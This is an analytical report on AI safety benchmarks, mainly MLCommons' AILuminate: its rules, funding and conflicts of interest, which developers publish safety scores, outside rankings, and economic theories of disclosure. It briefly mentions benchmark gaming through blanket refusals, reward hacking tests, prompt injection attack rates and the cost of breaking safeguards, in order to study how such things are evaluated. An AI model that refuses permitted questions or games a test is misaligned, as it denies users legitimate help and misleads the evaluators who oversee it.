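Letting sponsors keep their systems off the list could skew the published results, because a sponsor that expects a poor grade can opt out. Readers can't distinguish its system from one that MLCommons never considered. The four big vendors, which most buyers would look for, had no such choice, so this affects the rest of the list more.

The first grades don't show obvious favoritism. SiliconANGLE (2024), a technology news site, reported that two Claude models from Anthropic received Very Good, as did small open models from Google and Microsoft, while OpenAI's GPT-4o received Good. Anthropic's models were among the top-graded even though the company had no author on the paper and no seat on the board. A handful of grades can't rule out a subtler bias.

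### Rules for developers

Ghosh and colleagues set out three main rules for developers who want to use their results.

The most important rule discourages developers from gaming the benchmark with techniques that raise the score without a matching gain in safety. MLCommons may exclude a system for this. A developer may not, for example, study the topics in the hazard categories and train its system to refuse questions about them. Suppose a developer trained its chatbot to refuse every question that mentions self-harm, including one from a school nurse who is writing a leaflet. The chatbot's grade for that category would go up, so MLCommons would have to find the problem by some means other than its own scores. Honest developers may also find the rule hard to apply, because MLCommons offers the practice test so that they can tune their systems.

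A developer that cites a result from a retired version must state prominently that the result is obsolete and that nobody should base a safety decision on it. New results from a retired version are acceptable only for internal development, or in scientific papers that also report results from the newest version. These rules make sense because the reference system changes over time.

The third requirement is that the system a developer advertises has the same weights, safety features and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) as the system MLCommons tested. If a developer changes even one sentence of the system prompt, it has to present the result as an untested system. Companies change these prompts often, so a developer that followed the rule strictly might be able to advertise its grade for only a few weeks.

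MLCommons can use technical checks and periodic declarations from developers to verify that they follow its rules. If they break a rule, even accidentally, it can restrict the use of its trademarks, publicly correct the record or permanently ban a system from the benchmark.

The effect of a permanent ban depends on how much the developer wants to be on the list. It would hurt a startup that relies on its grade to sell to banks. A large developer that never asked for a test might hardly notice, and MLCommons would lose one of the results that readers most want to see. A public correction seems the more credible threat to a big company, since journalists could report it and MLCommons would lose nothing.

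The trademark gives MLCommons its legal control over advertising. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* require a developer that quotes its overall grade to state the language, the benchmark's full name and version, the system, and the date it looked up the result. The developer may not compare the grade with a result from any other benchmark, or with an AILuminate result from a different version or language. MLCommons bans everyone from publishing practice results, and the ban also covers the demonstration prompts.

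These restrictions protect buyers from misleading claims, such as a practice score that a company presents as an official one. But the ban on unofficial results has no exception for independent researchers. Read literally, it would stop a university group from running the public demonstration prompts on a chatbot and reporting under the AILuminate name that the chatbot did badly. Trademark law probably could not prevent a researcher from stating a fact, but a cautious researcher might not want to risk a legal dispute. AILuminate needs outside checks more than most benchmarks do, because so much of it is secret.

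The guidelines include a contact for questions and reports of violations but no record of past cases. If MLCommons published one, even an empty one, developers could see whether it enforces its rules.

### Why drafts leave out the names

MLCommons instead withheld the models' names from the results of its first draft, version 0.5. This was fair to the developers, given how unreliable the evaluator was. A grade that the data didn't support could have hurt or helped a named company. Anonymity probably also makes developers more willing to tolerate an experiment.

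When a draft hides the models' names, outsiders can't compare a grade with their own experience of the model, and buyers can't use it. Such a draft therefore can't meet the definition of an industry standard, however many systems it covers. This is harmless if a full version soon replaces the draft, as happened with version 0.5 after less than eight months, but the jailbreak benchmark has been a draft for longer.

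### The Global Assurance Program

In February 2026, MLCommons announced a program that would turn AILuminate from a published list of grades into something companies could use routinely. The announcement has three parts, and nearly all of it describes future plans.

- A testing service. Developers would run practice tests while they adjust a model and an official test before release, on private benchmarks that aren't yet saturated.
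- A risk label. MLCommons would condense the results into a label that a purchasing manager or a company board could understand without reading about entropy thresholds.
- A global framework. Regional groups and particular industries would get the technical means to develop their own versions of the benchmark.

By April 2025, MLCommons' *Technical Users* already invited developers to use the practice test until their model was ready and then submit it for an official evaluation. The program would presumably make this testing more regular and connect it to a developer's release process.

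In May 2026, the MLCommons page on the AILuminate family described its work on safety, jailbreaks, agents and multimodal systems (those that handle images as well as text), but not the program or the label. The February announcement therefore shows what MLCommons and its backers intended, but it isn't yet evidence of adoption. The omission doesn't show that the program has stalled, because three months is a short time for a project of this size and web pages often lag behind the work.

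The label could be the most useful part, since few buyers will study 12 category grades. It would also magnify any mistakes in the benchmark. Like the overall grade, a simple label could hide a bad result in one category, and its readers would be the least likely to look further.

### Can the industry pay for its own test?

MLCommons has a conflict of interest because companies pay for its work, supply most of its directors and then receive grades from it. It has a reason to keep them happy, as do other certifiers that depend on fees from the firms they certify. Even if nobody falsified a result, a group that works by consensus could settle on slightly more lenient definitions without seeing it as a favor to anyone.

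Some changes between versions 0.5 and 1.0 suit developers, such as the kinder grade names and the end of the worst-category rule, but other choices go against their interests. MLCommons accepted that the test would wrongly flag more of their systems' responses, and it set a standard for Excellent that no system could meet at the time. A tester that mainly wanted to please its sponsors would probably have given some top grades at the launch. On balance, MLCommons seems to have wanted a credible test more than a flattering one.

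Outside scrutiny has been limited. According to MLCommons' *Resources*, researchers at the UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit safety-science organization, worked with observers from the working group to assess the benchmark's reliability. Their assessment is valuable, but one of the UL researchers also co-wrote the AILuminate paper. The paper's checklist of safeguards records that its answers were affirmed by "Peter and Kurt", presumably MLCommons' president, Peter Mattson, and its engineer Kurt Bollacker. MLCommons' tax return reports no independent audit of its 2024 accounts.

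MLCommons' defenders could reply that only the industry has the money, access and motive to maintain a safety test for years. Ghosh and colleagues make part of this argument when they write that the consortium brings more resources and more sustained development than academia alone could.

AILuminate needs money every year to buy fresh prompts, retrain the judges and test new systems, and research grants usually run out. A government could fund this work instead of companies, as Singapore's does for the AI Verify Foundation, but government funding would bring its own political pressures.

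The need for access is a weaker argument for cooperating with developers in this case. An AILuminate tester only has to send prompts and read the replies, which anyone with a paid account can do for most commercial chatbots. Developers' cooperation matters more for testing a model before its release, or for making sure that developers don't keep the secret prompts.

Companies benefit from a shared test if it reassures their customers or saves the companies from answering a dozen different questionnaires. They would have less reason to keep paying for a test that embarrassed them. Industry funding can therefore keep a benchmark running without ensuring that it stays demanding.

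If the conflict of interest has held back adoption, it is probably because buyers and regulators doubt a grade that the industry paid for. It can't easily explain reluctance among developers, who would have little reason to avoid a tester that favored them.

MLCommons could ease much of the doubt without finding new funders. It could publish how much each sponsor pays toward AILuminate and how often the evaluator is wrong. It could also let a group with no role in the project check a sample of the official results, and give nonprofit members a vote, since they already pay the same dues as companies.

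## Which safety scores developers and outside testers publish

Buyers can only use a grade if it has been published, and developers publish very few scores on shared safety benchmarks. The models with public AILuminate grades date from 2024. Outside testers fill some of the gaps, and several launched new rankings in 2026, but they mostly use their own tests.

### What developers report

Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven leading models had reported scores on nine capability benchmarks and nine safety or responsibility benchmarks.

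| Model | Developer | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Safety or responsibility benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | Google | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | Mistral | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | 0 | 0 |

Developers reported 36 of 63 possible capability scores and 5 of 63 possible safety scores. Three of the five safety scores are for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2's only safety score is on StrongREJECT, which tests how well a model refuses forbidden requests, and no other model in the table has a score on that test. So only Claude and Mistral could have scores on the same safety benchmark, and a buyer couldn't use any of the nine safety benchmarks to compare more than two of the seven models.

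Not all developers report capability scores either. Meta and Mistral reported only three each and xAI reported none, so xAI's lack of safety scores is weak evidence of its attitude to safety tests in particular. Google and DeepSeek provide stronger evidence, because they reported most of the capability scores and none of the safety scores. Google also supplied one of the three chairs of the AILuminate working group, so helping to write a shared safety test evidently doesn't commit a company to reporting scores on others.

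The count depends on which benchmarks Stanford HAI chose. Some of its nine safety benchmarks measure what a model knows or can do. For example, Cybench tests hacking skill, and WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so the number of reported scores for behavior may be even lower than five. But the safety benchmarks that Stanford HAI dates all come from 2021 to 2024, whereas its capability list includes a mathematics competition from 2025. If a developer had switched to a newer safety test, the count would leave out its score.

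AILuminate isn't among the nine, so this count can't show whether any developer cites its AILuminate grade when it releases a model.

Stanford HAI also pointed out this gap in its 2024 and 2025 reports. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier count by Paul Röttger and colleagues, who found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. As of March 2024, developers and testers had used only 12 of them to evaluate leading models. Kaiyom and colleagues point out that nothing ensured anyone would run the benchmarks on the major models.

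### What outsiders can score without the developers

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models created HELM Safety to try to fix this. The team ran five existing safety benchmarks on 24 models and published the results with the models named. It later added more models. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compiled the scores for eight developers. It also compiled scores from a second Stanford test, HELM AIR, which covers a wider range of risks, including legal and societal ones. The best possible score on both tests is 1.

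| Developer | HELM Safety average | HarmBench (one of its five parts) | HELM AIR average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Meta | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| xAI | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not tested | not tested | 0.79 |
| Z.ai | not tested | not tested | 0.55 |

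The two missing HELM Safety scores were for newer models that Stanford hadn't tested yet. Stanford HAI's chart of HELM Safety results includes other models from both developers, so the delay was probably due to limited time or money rather than lack of access.

Stanford could score Grok 4, even though xAI released its next model, Grok 4.1, without scores on any of the 18 benchmarks Stanford HAI counted. Stanford's scores count because the definition of an industry standard accepts scores from outside testers. On coverage alone, HELM Safety came closer to meeting that definition than anything the developers reported themselves.

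Most well-known ranking sites provide little information about safety. Stanford HAI names Artificial Analysis, Epoch and Arena as platforms that shape how people see a model's performance, and the vast majority of their tests cover reasoning, coding, mathematics, or work with images and other media.

### How current AILuminate's grades are

In September 2025, MLCommons' English list had 15 graded systems. The newest were two Mistral models from October or November 2024, and the rest included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Stanford HAI's 2026 report also shows a grade for Phi 4, a Microsoft model from December 2024 that was not on the September list. The same report's count of benchmark scores includes Claude Opus 4.5, which came out about a year after the newest Claude with an AILuminate grade.

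The French list was even shorter, with three systems in January 2026, all of which were also on the English list. Below them, MLCommons named three others that met its requirements but had no grade: versions of xAI's Grok 3, Tencent's Hunyuan and NVIDIA's Nemotron. According to MLCommons, their providers either prohibit benchmarking or had asked it to leave out their results, but it doesn't specify which reason applies to which company.

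NVIDIA didn't have its own model graded, which is surprising because it helped write the benchmark, has authors on the AILuminate paper and has a director on MLCommons' board. A general clause in a software license could explain the omission, so it doesn't prove that NVIDIA objected to the test. The version names date the Grok and Hunyuan systems to February 2025, so they are newer than any system known to have a public grade.

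MLCommons deserves credit for naming the omitted systems, which it didn't do on the English list. But because it is willing to leave systems out, its coverage depends on the developers. Stanford published scores for Grok 4, and other outside testers have since published scores for later versions. If MLCommons did the same, it would probably cover more of the market, but it could strain its relations with the companies that fund it.

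MLCommons also tests many more models than it lists publicly. It had benchmarked 109 models by May 2026, about seven times the number of systems on its two public lists. The rest probably include models tested privately and models tested for the draft jailbreak benchmark, for which MLCommons focuses on open-weight models and withholds their names.

The Chinese and Hindi versions are also overdue. They were expected in 2025, according to TechBullion's *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*. Developers' reluctance can't be the whole reason the grades are old, since MLCommons could have tested newer open-weight models without their help. A shortage of money or volunteers seems at least as likely.

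### The rankings of 2026

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, launched a ranking of AI models' safeguards in July 2026. It chose four leading models and tested them under identical conditions (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The score estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get a model to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

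A board member can understand a price in dollars more easily than a percentage of violating responses. But the price depends heavily on the tester's skill and tools, so the figures for the two models that failed are better for comparing those models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

Along with the ranking, FAR.AI published a minimum standard consisting entirely of defenses that leading developers already use in their products. MLCommons instead bases AILuminate's standard on small open models.

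In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark. It developed the benchmark with the US government's AI standards center, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale tested roughly 30 models on 600 private questions that have both legitimate and dangerous uses.

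The models answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. These figures measure capability. The Scale researchers also looked at behavior and found that even when a model identified that a question might have a dangerous use, it usually answered. They had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

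FedScoop gives these results only for the models as a group and doesn't report who paid for the work. The two partners used a type of research agreement that generally lets a US agency contribute staff and equipment but not pay its private partner, so Scale may have covered much of the cost. Unlike AILuminate, DualChem has a government partner that helped choose what to measure and may use the results. Scale's head of policy called DualChem another tool for the government to assess AI risk, but that description doesn't show that any government decision depends on a score yet.

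Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* publicly ranked models by how well they avoided harmful responses to prompts written to provoke them. Scale meant the ranking to track the whole field's progress, but marked it as deprecated in January 2025, which at least warns readers not to rely on the old scores. DualChem covers only one subject, so it doesn't replace that ranking.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker is the largest of the three. It launched in December 2026 with reports on 78 models. The newest reports covered models from the previous month, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan chooses the models, keeps the test items private and releases its charts and data under a license that lets anyone reuse them with credit. It also promises to test each new release and publish every result.

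Coverage within the tracker is still uneven. The two benchmarks on safeguards against chemical and biological misuse each cover 54 models, but the reward hacking benchmark covers only 20. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon has 8.

The results also vary widely between models. One benchmark tests resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. The news site iAfrica reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable, at 94.3%. Another Google model did badly on reward hacking, so a company's rank depends a good deal on the benchmark.

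Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations and controls what it publishes, but it has ties to the industry. It says Anthropic and OpenAI use its platform, and leading AI companies have contributed prize money to its public attack competitions, which supply attacks for its tests. It has also developed 12 new benchmarks with NVIDIA, although the very poor result for NVIDIA's model suggests that this partnership hasn't made Gray Swan much more lenient.

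Gray Swan also has a less obvious conflict of interest. It sells software that protects AI agents from prompt injection, so it benefits when customers believe that models are vulnerable. MLCommons has the opposite incentive, to avoid making its members' models look bad. These conflicts don't show that the scores are wrong, but a buyer could trust a result more if both testers reported it.

Smaller projects add more criteria. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) grades 17 models on human rights, support for democracy, historical accuracy and avoidance of socially harmful actions. The results are preliminary, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model near the top of the list to receive an A.

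The outside testers use different methods but partly agree on which developers lead. Anthropic and OpenAI come out ahead in both HELM tests, in FAR.AI's ranking and on EuroSafeAI's list, though prompt injection is a partial exception. This agreement makes it less likely that the scores are mostly noise. But buyers still have no common scale, and the testers could share biases, such as favoring models that refuse more often.

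### Tests that rival developers join

OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no authors on the AILuminate paper, have taken part in other shared tests. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public competition to attack 13 leading models through prompt injection. Gray Swan designed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks, and every model failed some of the time. NIST describes a paper, apparently on the same competition, that its AI center published with Gray Swan, the British institute and several leading developers.

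Rivals will therefore cooperate on an outside safety test under some conditions. The competition probably gave them many new attacks to study before criminals find them, which AILuminate doesn't provide. Those attacks are more useful to an engineer than a grade of Good on familiar hazards.

Some outside scrutiny doesn't produce a comparable score. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four research organizations would work as "embedded assessors" with access to some of its internal tools and models. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, who said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the organizations seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects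 to deepen the relationships.

Embedded assessors could learn what no chatbot test can show, such as whether a company ignored a warning before a release. But each organization looks at a different aspect of safety, so a buyer won't be able to use these findings to compare OpenAI with Google.

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of 12 research organizations that calls for independent evaluation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of its members share staff and funders with one another, with the AI industry and with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has heavily funded AI safety. For instance, the head of one member organization used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such ties are a reason to question the evaluators' independence, though they aren't evidence that anyone changed a result.

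Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, addresses possible conflicts of interest by publishing figures on its funding. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that in 2025, 32% of its revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees. It took no money from the companies themselves and did no paid evaluations. Some readers will find the combined 38% too much, but the disclosure lets them judge for themselves.

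### What a missing score can mean

A developer may leave out a score because it never ran the test, disliked the result, or now uses a harder test of its own. A count of published scores doesn't show which reason applies, but combining it with scores from outside testers gives some clues.

By Stanford HAI's count, OpenAI reported only one safety score for GPT-5.2, on StrongREJECT, and none on HarmBench. Yet GPT-5, a slightly older OpenAI model, scored 0.98 on HarmBench in Stanford's own test, the highest of the six models tested. If GPT-5.2 does about as well, OpenAI left out a good score, and fear of embarrassment can't explain why. OpenAI may have thought that the test was too easy or that few customers would care.

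The pattern across companies fits the embarrassment explanation better. Six developers appear in both Stanford HAI's count and the HELM Safety results. Of these, only Anthropic and OpenAI reported any of the nine safety benchmarks, and they have the two highest HELM Safety averages. If reporting had nothing to do with scores, the two companies that reported would still be the top two about one time in 15, since six companies form 15 possible pairs. The two sources also cover somewhat different models, so the evidence is only suggestive.

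Even if the pattern is real, at least two explanations would produce the same table. Companies with poor scores may withhold them, or companies that care more about safety may both train their models more carefully and report more.

A developer's customers may also affect what it publishes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly score of how much AI companies disclose about their models, covered 13 companies in 2025. According to Stanford HAI, the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but companies that sell mainly to other businesses tended to do better. IBM scored 95 and Writer, which sells AI tools to companies, scored 72, compared with 46 for Anthropic, 35 for OpenAI and 14 for xAI. Business customers may demand more disclosure, or companies that are already open may find it easier to win such customers. The index also covers more than safety, including training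 data, so it can't show that business customers ask for safety scores.

Evidence about timing would be more useful than another count. If developers stopped reporting a test soon after an outsider published a bad score, embarrassment would become a much more plausible explanation. If they started reporting one soon after large customers asked for it, that would suggest they were responding to demand. Developers could also list every safety test they ran on a model, even those whose scores they keep private, so that readers could tell whether a missing score was withheld or the test was never run.

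## Economic theory on why companies disclose or withhold scores

Economists argue that companies would publish their scores voluntarily if buyers assumed the worst about any company that didn't, because every company except the worst would gain by publishing. Most AI developers don't publish scores on shared safety benchmarks, so at least one of the argument's conditions probably fails for them.

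### The unraveling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the reasoning with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about the number inside but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, they should assume that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even if it is a monopolist.

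Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about his product. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding data and treats the missing data as bad news, the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything that matters.

With several companies, disclosure spreads in steps, which is why economists call it unraveling. Suppose developers A, B, C and D have violating-response rates of 0.2%, 0.6%, 1.4% and 1.8%. Buyers know the four rates, but not which developer has which. They assume that every silent developer has the average rate of the silent group.

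| Already published | Rate buyers assume for the silent | Next to gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.0% | A (0.2%) |
| A | 1.27% | B (0.6%) |
| A and B | 1.6% | C (1.4%) |
| A, B and C | 1.8% | Nobody |

At first, C prefers not to publish, because buyers assume its rate is 1.0%, which is better than its true rate. Once A and B have published, buyers would assume a rate worse than C's true one if it stayed silent, so C does better by publishing. D gains nothing by publishing, but buyers can work out its rate anyway.

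### Do the conditions hold for safety scores?

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on many markets, lists eight assumptions behind this result. If any one fails, the unraveling could stop. For AI safety scores, the most doubtful assumptions are that publishing costs nothing, that buyers can check a score, that they notice when one is missing, and that they agree on which score is better.

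If publishing costs money, the process stops partway. Suppose publishing costs $250,000, and a developer gains $1 million in sales for each percentage point by which buyers lower their estimate of its rate. A gains $800,000 and B about $670,000, so both publish. C would gain only $200,000, less than the cost of publishing, so it doesn't publish, and buyers can't tell it apart from D.

Running a safety test probably costs a large developer little, since Stanford tested dozens of models without their developers' help. The developer may worry more about future scores. Dranove and Jin note that a seller with a good score today may fear having to publish a worse one later. This worry is realistic with AILuminate because its reference system improves over time, so an unchanged chatbot can drop a grade.

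Developers also pay to run and publish capability tests, so cost alone can't explain why they treat safety tests differently. Cost wasn't the main obstacle in American health insurance either. Dranove and Jin report that only about half of health maintenance organizations voluntarily disclosed their quality through the industry's main accreditation body. Some of the others had already submitted their data but told the body not to publish it under their names.

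The second condition is that buyers can check what a company tells them. Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. An AILuminate grade falls between the two. Buyers can look it up on MLCommons' list, but they can't check the secret evaluator's verdicts or easily confirm that the chatbot still has the settings MLCommons tested. A developer's score on its own private test is closer to the doctor's claim.

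A certificate can even mislead. Dranove and Jin describe a study in which websites with TRUSTe's seal of trustworthiness were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, apparently because TRUSTe did little checking. MLCommons does far more checking than TRUSTe did, but the example shows why buyers might reasonably discount a certificate they can't verify.

Buyers also have to notice when a score is missing. In the example, suppose publishing is free but some buyers infer nothing from a missing score and assume that every developer without one has the average rate of 1.0%. When C publishes its rate of 1.4%, it looks better to buyers who had assumed 1.6% and worse to those who had assumed 1.0%. C gains only if more than two thirds of buyers had assumed 1.6%.

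Salad dressing sales provide good evidence that buyers' inattention matters. Before the United States required nutrition labels, many makers of high-fat dressings didn't state the fat content, although they could have done so cheaply and credibly. The fattiest of these dressings lost significant sales once the law required disclosure, so shoppers evidently hadn't assumed that unlabeled dressings were among the fattiest.

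A study of retired federal employees found that published ratings led only 0.7% to change health plans. Companies that buy AI systems may pay closer attention, since they buy on a larger scale and often have staff to vet suppliers. But even a careful buyer may not know that a score is missing, because MLCommons doesn't name every system it leaves off its lists.

A missing score may also mean that the developer never ran the test. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) models a market in which only some sellers learn their own quality, and finds that disclosure stays partial. AILuminate's private practice test could have the same effect, because outsiders can't distinguish a developer that got a poor practice result from one that never took the test.

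Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a few results. Suppose a developer has run nine safety tests and buyers will read only three results. The developer reports its best three, and buyers assume that the other six are no better than the worst one they read. Buyers aren't misled, but they learn less than they would from all nine. If each developer picks its own best three, there may be no test on which buyers can compare them all. That resembles the scattered reporting of safety scores that Stanford HAI found. But the same developers mostly reported scores on the same capability tests, so limited attention can't be the whole explanation unless buyers pay more attention to capability.

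Finally, unraveling requires buyers to agree on what counts as better. Some buyers may regard a very low violation rate as a sign that a chatbot refuses too much, and because AILuminate doesn't penalize needless refusals, they can't tell from its grade whether that is so. A similar problem arose when New York and Pennsylvania published hospitals' death rates from heart surgery. A hospital could improve its figures by turning away the sickest patients, and Dranove and Jin cite evidence that some did.

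Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that a high-quality firm may withhold information about its quality even when disclosure is free, if products have several attributes and buyers have different preferences. Better information can make buyers more willing to switch for a lower price, which reduces profits for both the better and the worse firm.

The safest developer may have a simpler reason to keep quiet, which is that customers may not know its chatbot gives violating responses at all until they see the score. A rate of 0.2% compares well with 1.8%, but it still means 24 violating responses to 12,000 prompts. Dranove and Jin use a similar argument to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to disclose long-term harm, even if its own brand was less harmful than the others.

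Of the four conditions, attention and agreement seem least likely to hold for AI safety. These two conditions could also explain why developers publish capability scores more readily than safety scores, since buyers ask what a model can do and generally agree that more correct answers are better.

### Who pays for upkeep?

Even if every developer wanted a shared benchmark, each might prefer that the others pay for it. Economists call something a public good when it is hard to exclude people who don't pay and one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others. Much of a benchmark's value fits this definition. For example, if a benchmark makes customers more willing to trust chatbots, developers that contributed nothing benefit too.

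Suppose maintaining the benchmark costs $4 million a year and each of ten developers gains $1 million a year from it. If they split the bill, each pays $400,000 and comes out $600,000 ahead. But if the benefits are proportional to spending, each dollar a developer contributes produces $2.50 in total benefits, and that developer receives only 25 cents of it. So every developer has a reason to contribute nothing, although all ten would lose if the benchmark closed.

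Charging buyers for test results wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Dranove and Jin discuss restaurant guides, which are hard to sell because people can look for a restaurant with a long line outside. A small company could likewise copy a bank's choice of chatbot without paying for the test results behind it.

A shared test can also reduce another kind of free-riding, in which weak firms benefit from the good reputation of the rest of their industry. Industries sometimes certify their members to stop this. A careful developer might fund AILuminate for the same reason if it thought a careless rival's scandal would hurt its own sales.

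MLCommons reserves some benefits for contributors, such as votes for members and optional system testing for sponsors. Some companies do sponsor it, so not all of them free-ride, and its whole budget is small by the standards of the largest AI companies. Skilled people's time may be scarcer than money, because the work continues after release. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* reports that in the months after release, people found many more ways the benchmark could fail.

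### Shopping for a tester

A developer that wants an outside endorsement can choose whom to ask. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) studies this choice. A strict certifier is less likely to approve a product, but its approval persuades more buyers.

For example, suppose a strict tester approves 40% of systems and a lenient one approves 90%. An unknown startup would earn $10 million from the strict tester's approval but only $3 million from the lenient one's, because buyers need a lot of convincing. Its expected gain is $4 million from the strict tester and $2.7 million from the lenient one, so it chooses the strict one. A famous developer might earn $9 million from the lenient tester's approval, because its customers need less convincing. Its expected gain is then $8.1 million from the lenient tester and still $4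 million from the strict one, so it chooses the lenient one.

In Lerner and Tirole's model, the more attractive offerings go to the friendlier certifiers, so choosing a lenient tester isn't a sign of a bad product. Consistent with the model, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole found in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* that better technical standards tended to come from bodies that were friendlier to the companies proposing them.

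A developer's most lenient tester is usually the developer itself, which can report its own tests in a system card (the document that accompanies an AI model's release) and decide what to include. If the economic model is right, the best-known developers, which a common standard most needs to cover, have the least need for a strict outside grade.

Developers have also been reluctant to give up control over what outsiders publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the written safety commitments of 12 AI companies, and all 12 scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. These scores don't show that any company has suppressed a report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a trade-off in which keeping findings private may make developers more willing to let assessors in, but removes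 public pressure to fix the problems assessors find.

Certifiers in other fields often keep failures secret too. Academic journals, for example, don't list the papers they reject. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, explain that each seller wants this secrecy, so certifiers compete to offer it. Sellers then try the most demanding certifier first and turn to less demanding ones if rejected. Buyers come to suspect that anyone with a second-tier certificate was rejected elsewhere, which gives more sellers a reason to start with the most demanding certifier. In the model, sellers as a group would be better off if certifiers revealed rejections, but the effect on buyers is ambiguous.

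AI developers can do something similar by taking several tests in private and advertising the best result. They have less control over tests by FAR.AI and Gray Swan, which choose the models and publish the results themselves. Developers can then choose only which results to quote.

### What broad grades reward

In the unraveling example, buyers saw exact rates, but AILuminate's public list shows grades. If the reference system has a rate of 1.0%, A earns Very Good, D earns Fair, and B and C both earn Good, even though B gives 72 violating responses to the 12,000 prompts and C gives 168.

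C could cut its violating responses by more than half, to match B, and still get the same grade. B needs only 12 fewer violating responses to reach Very Good. A developer that cares mainly about the grade should therefore work hard to reduce violations when it is just short of a boundary, and otherwise spend its money elsewhere. No system could earn Excellent when the benchmark launched, so the safest systems could not stand out from others graded Very Good.

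However, broad grades can persuade more companies to publish. C stayed silent when developers published exact rates at a cost of $250,000. Under the grading system, buyers who see a Good assume a rate of 1.0%, the average of B and C. After A publishes, the developers still silent average 1.27%, so B or C gains about $270,000 by publishing next. The other then gains even more by following. Three developers publish instead of two, although buyers can no longer tell B from C. *Certification Design with Common Values* similarly concludes that a less precise certificate can give the market more information overall because more sellers seek it.

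Buyers may also find grades easier to use. In one study that Dranove and Jin review, General Motors employees responded to overall ratings of health plans but not to specific quality measures. AILuminate's exact rates are also uncertain, so some small differences between them would be due to chance. So although broad grades weaken incentives, replacing them with exact percentages wouldn't clearly be better.

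### What remains voluntary

The unraveling argument concerns companies that choose whether to publish their scores. It doesn't fit AILuminate's first results well, because MLCommons tested systems from the four best-known developers whether or not those developers asked. MLCommons also used its own criteria to pick the eight open-weight systems in the first full version of its jailbreak benchmark, though *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) says that MLCommons consulted industry partners before publishing.

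Developers still decide whether to help pay for the benchmark's upkeep, whether to submit new models and whether to cite their grades. The public-good problem applies to paying for upkeep. Unraveling applies most directly to submitting models, because a developer that doesn't submit its latest model leaves buyers with an old grade or none. If buyers assumed the worst about untested models, developers would have a strong reason to submit each new one.

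A developer that doesn't cite its public grade hides it only from buyers who don't look it up, but that may be most buyers. According to Dranove and Jin, restaurants usually did not display their hygiene reports until a law required them to, even though the results already existed.

### When a good score pays

However, companies in other markets have often profited from safety scores. In 1894 an association of American fire insurers set up the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee. This let makers of safe devices distinguish themselves from less safe competitors. Many health insurers refuse to pay for treatment at hospitals without accreditation, so an unaccredited hospital can lose business even if its patients never ask about accreditation.

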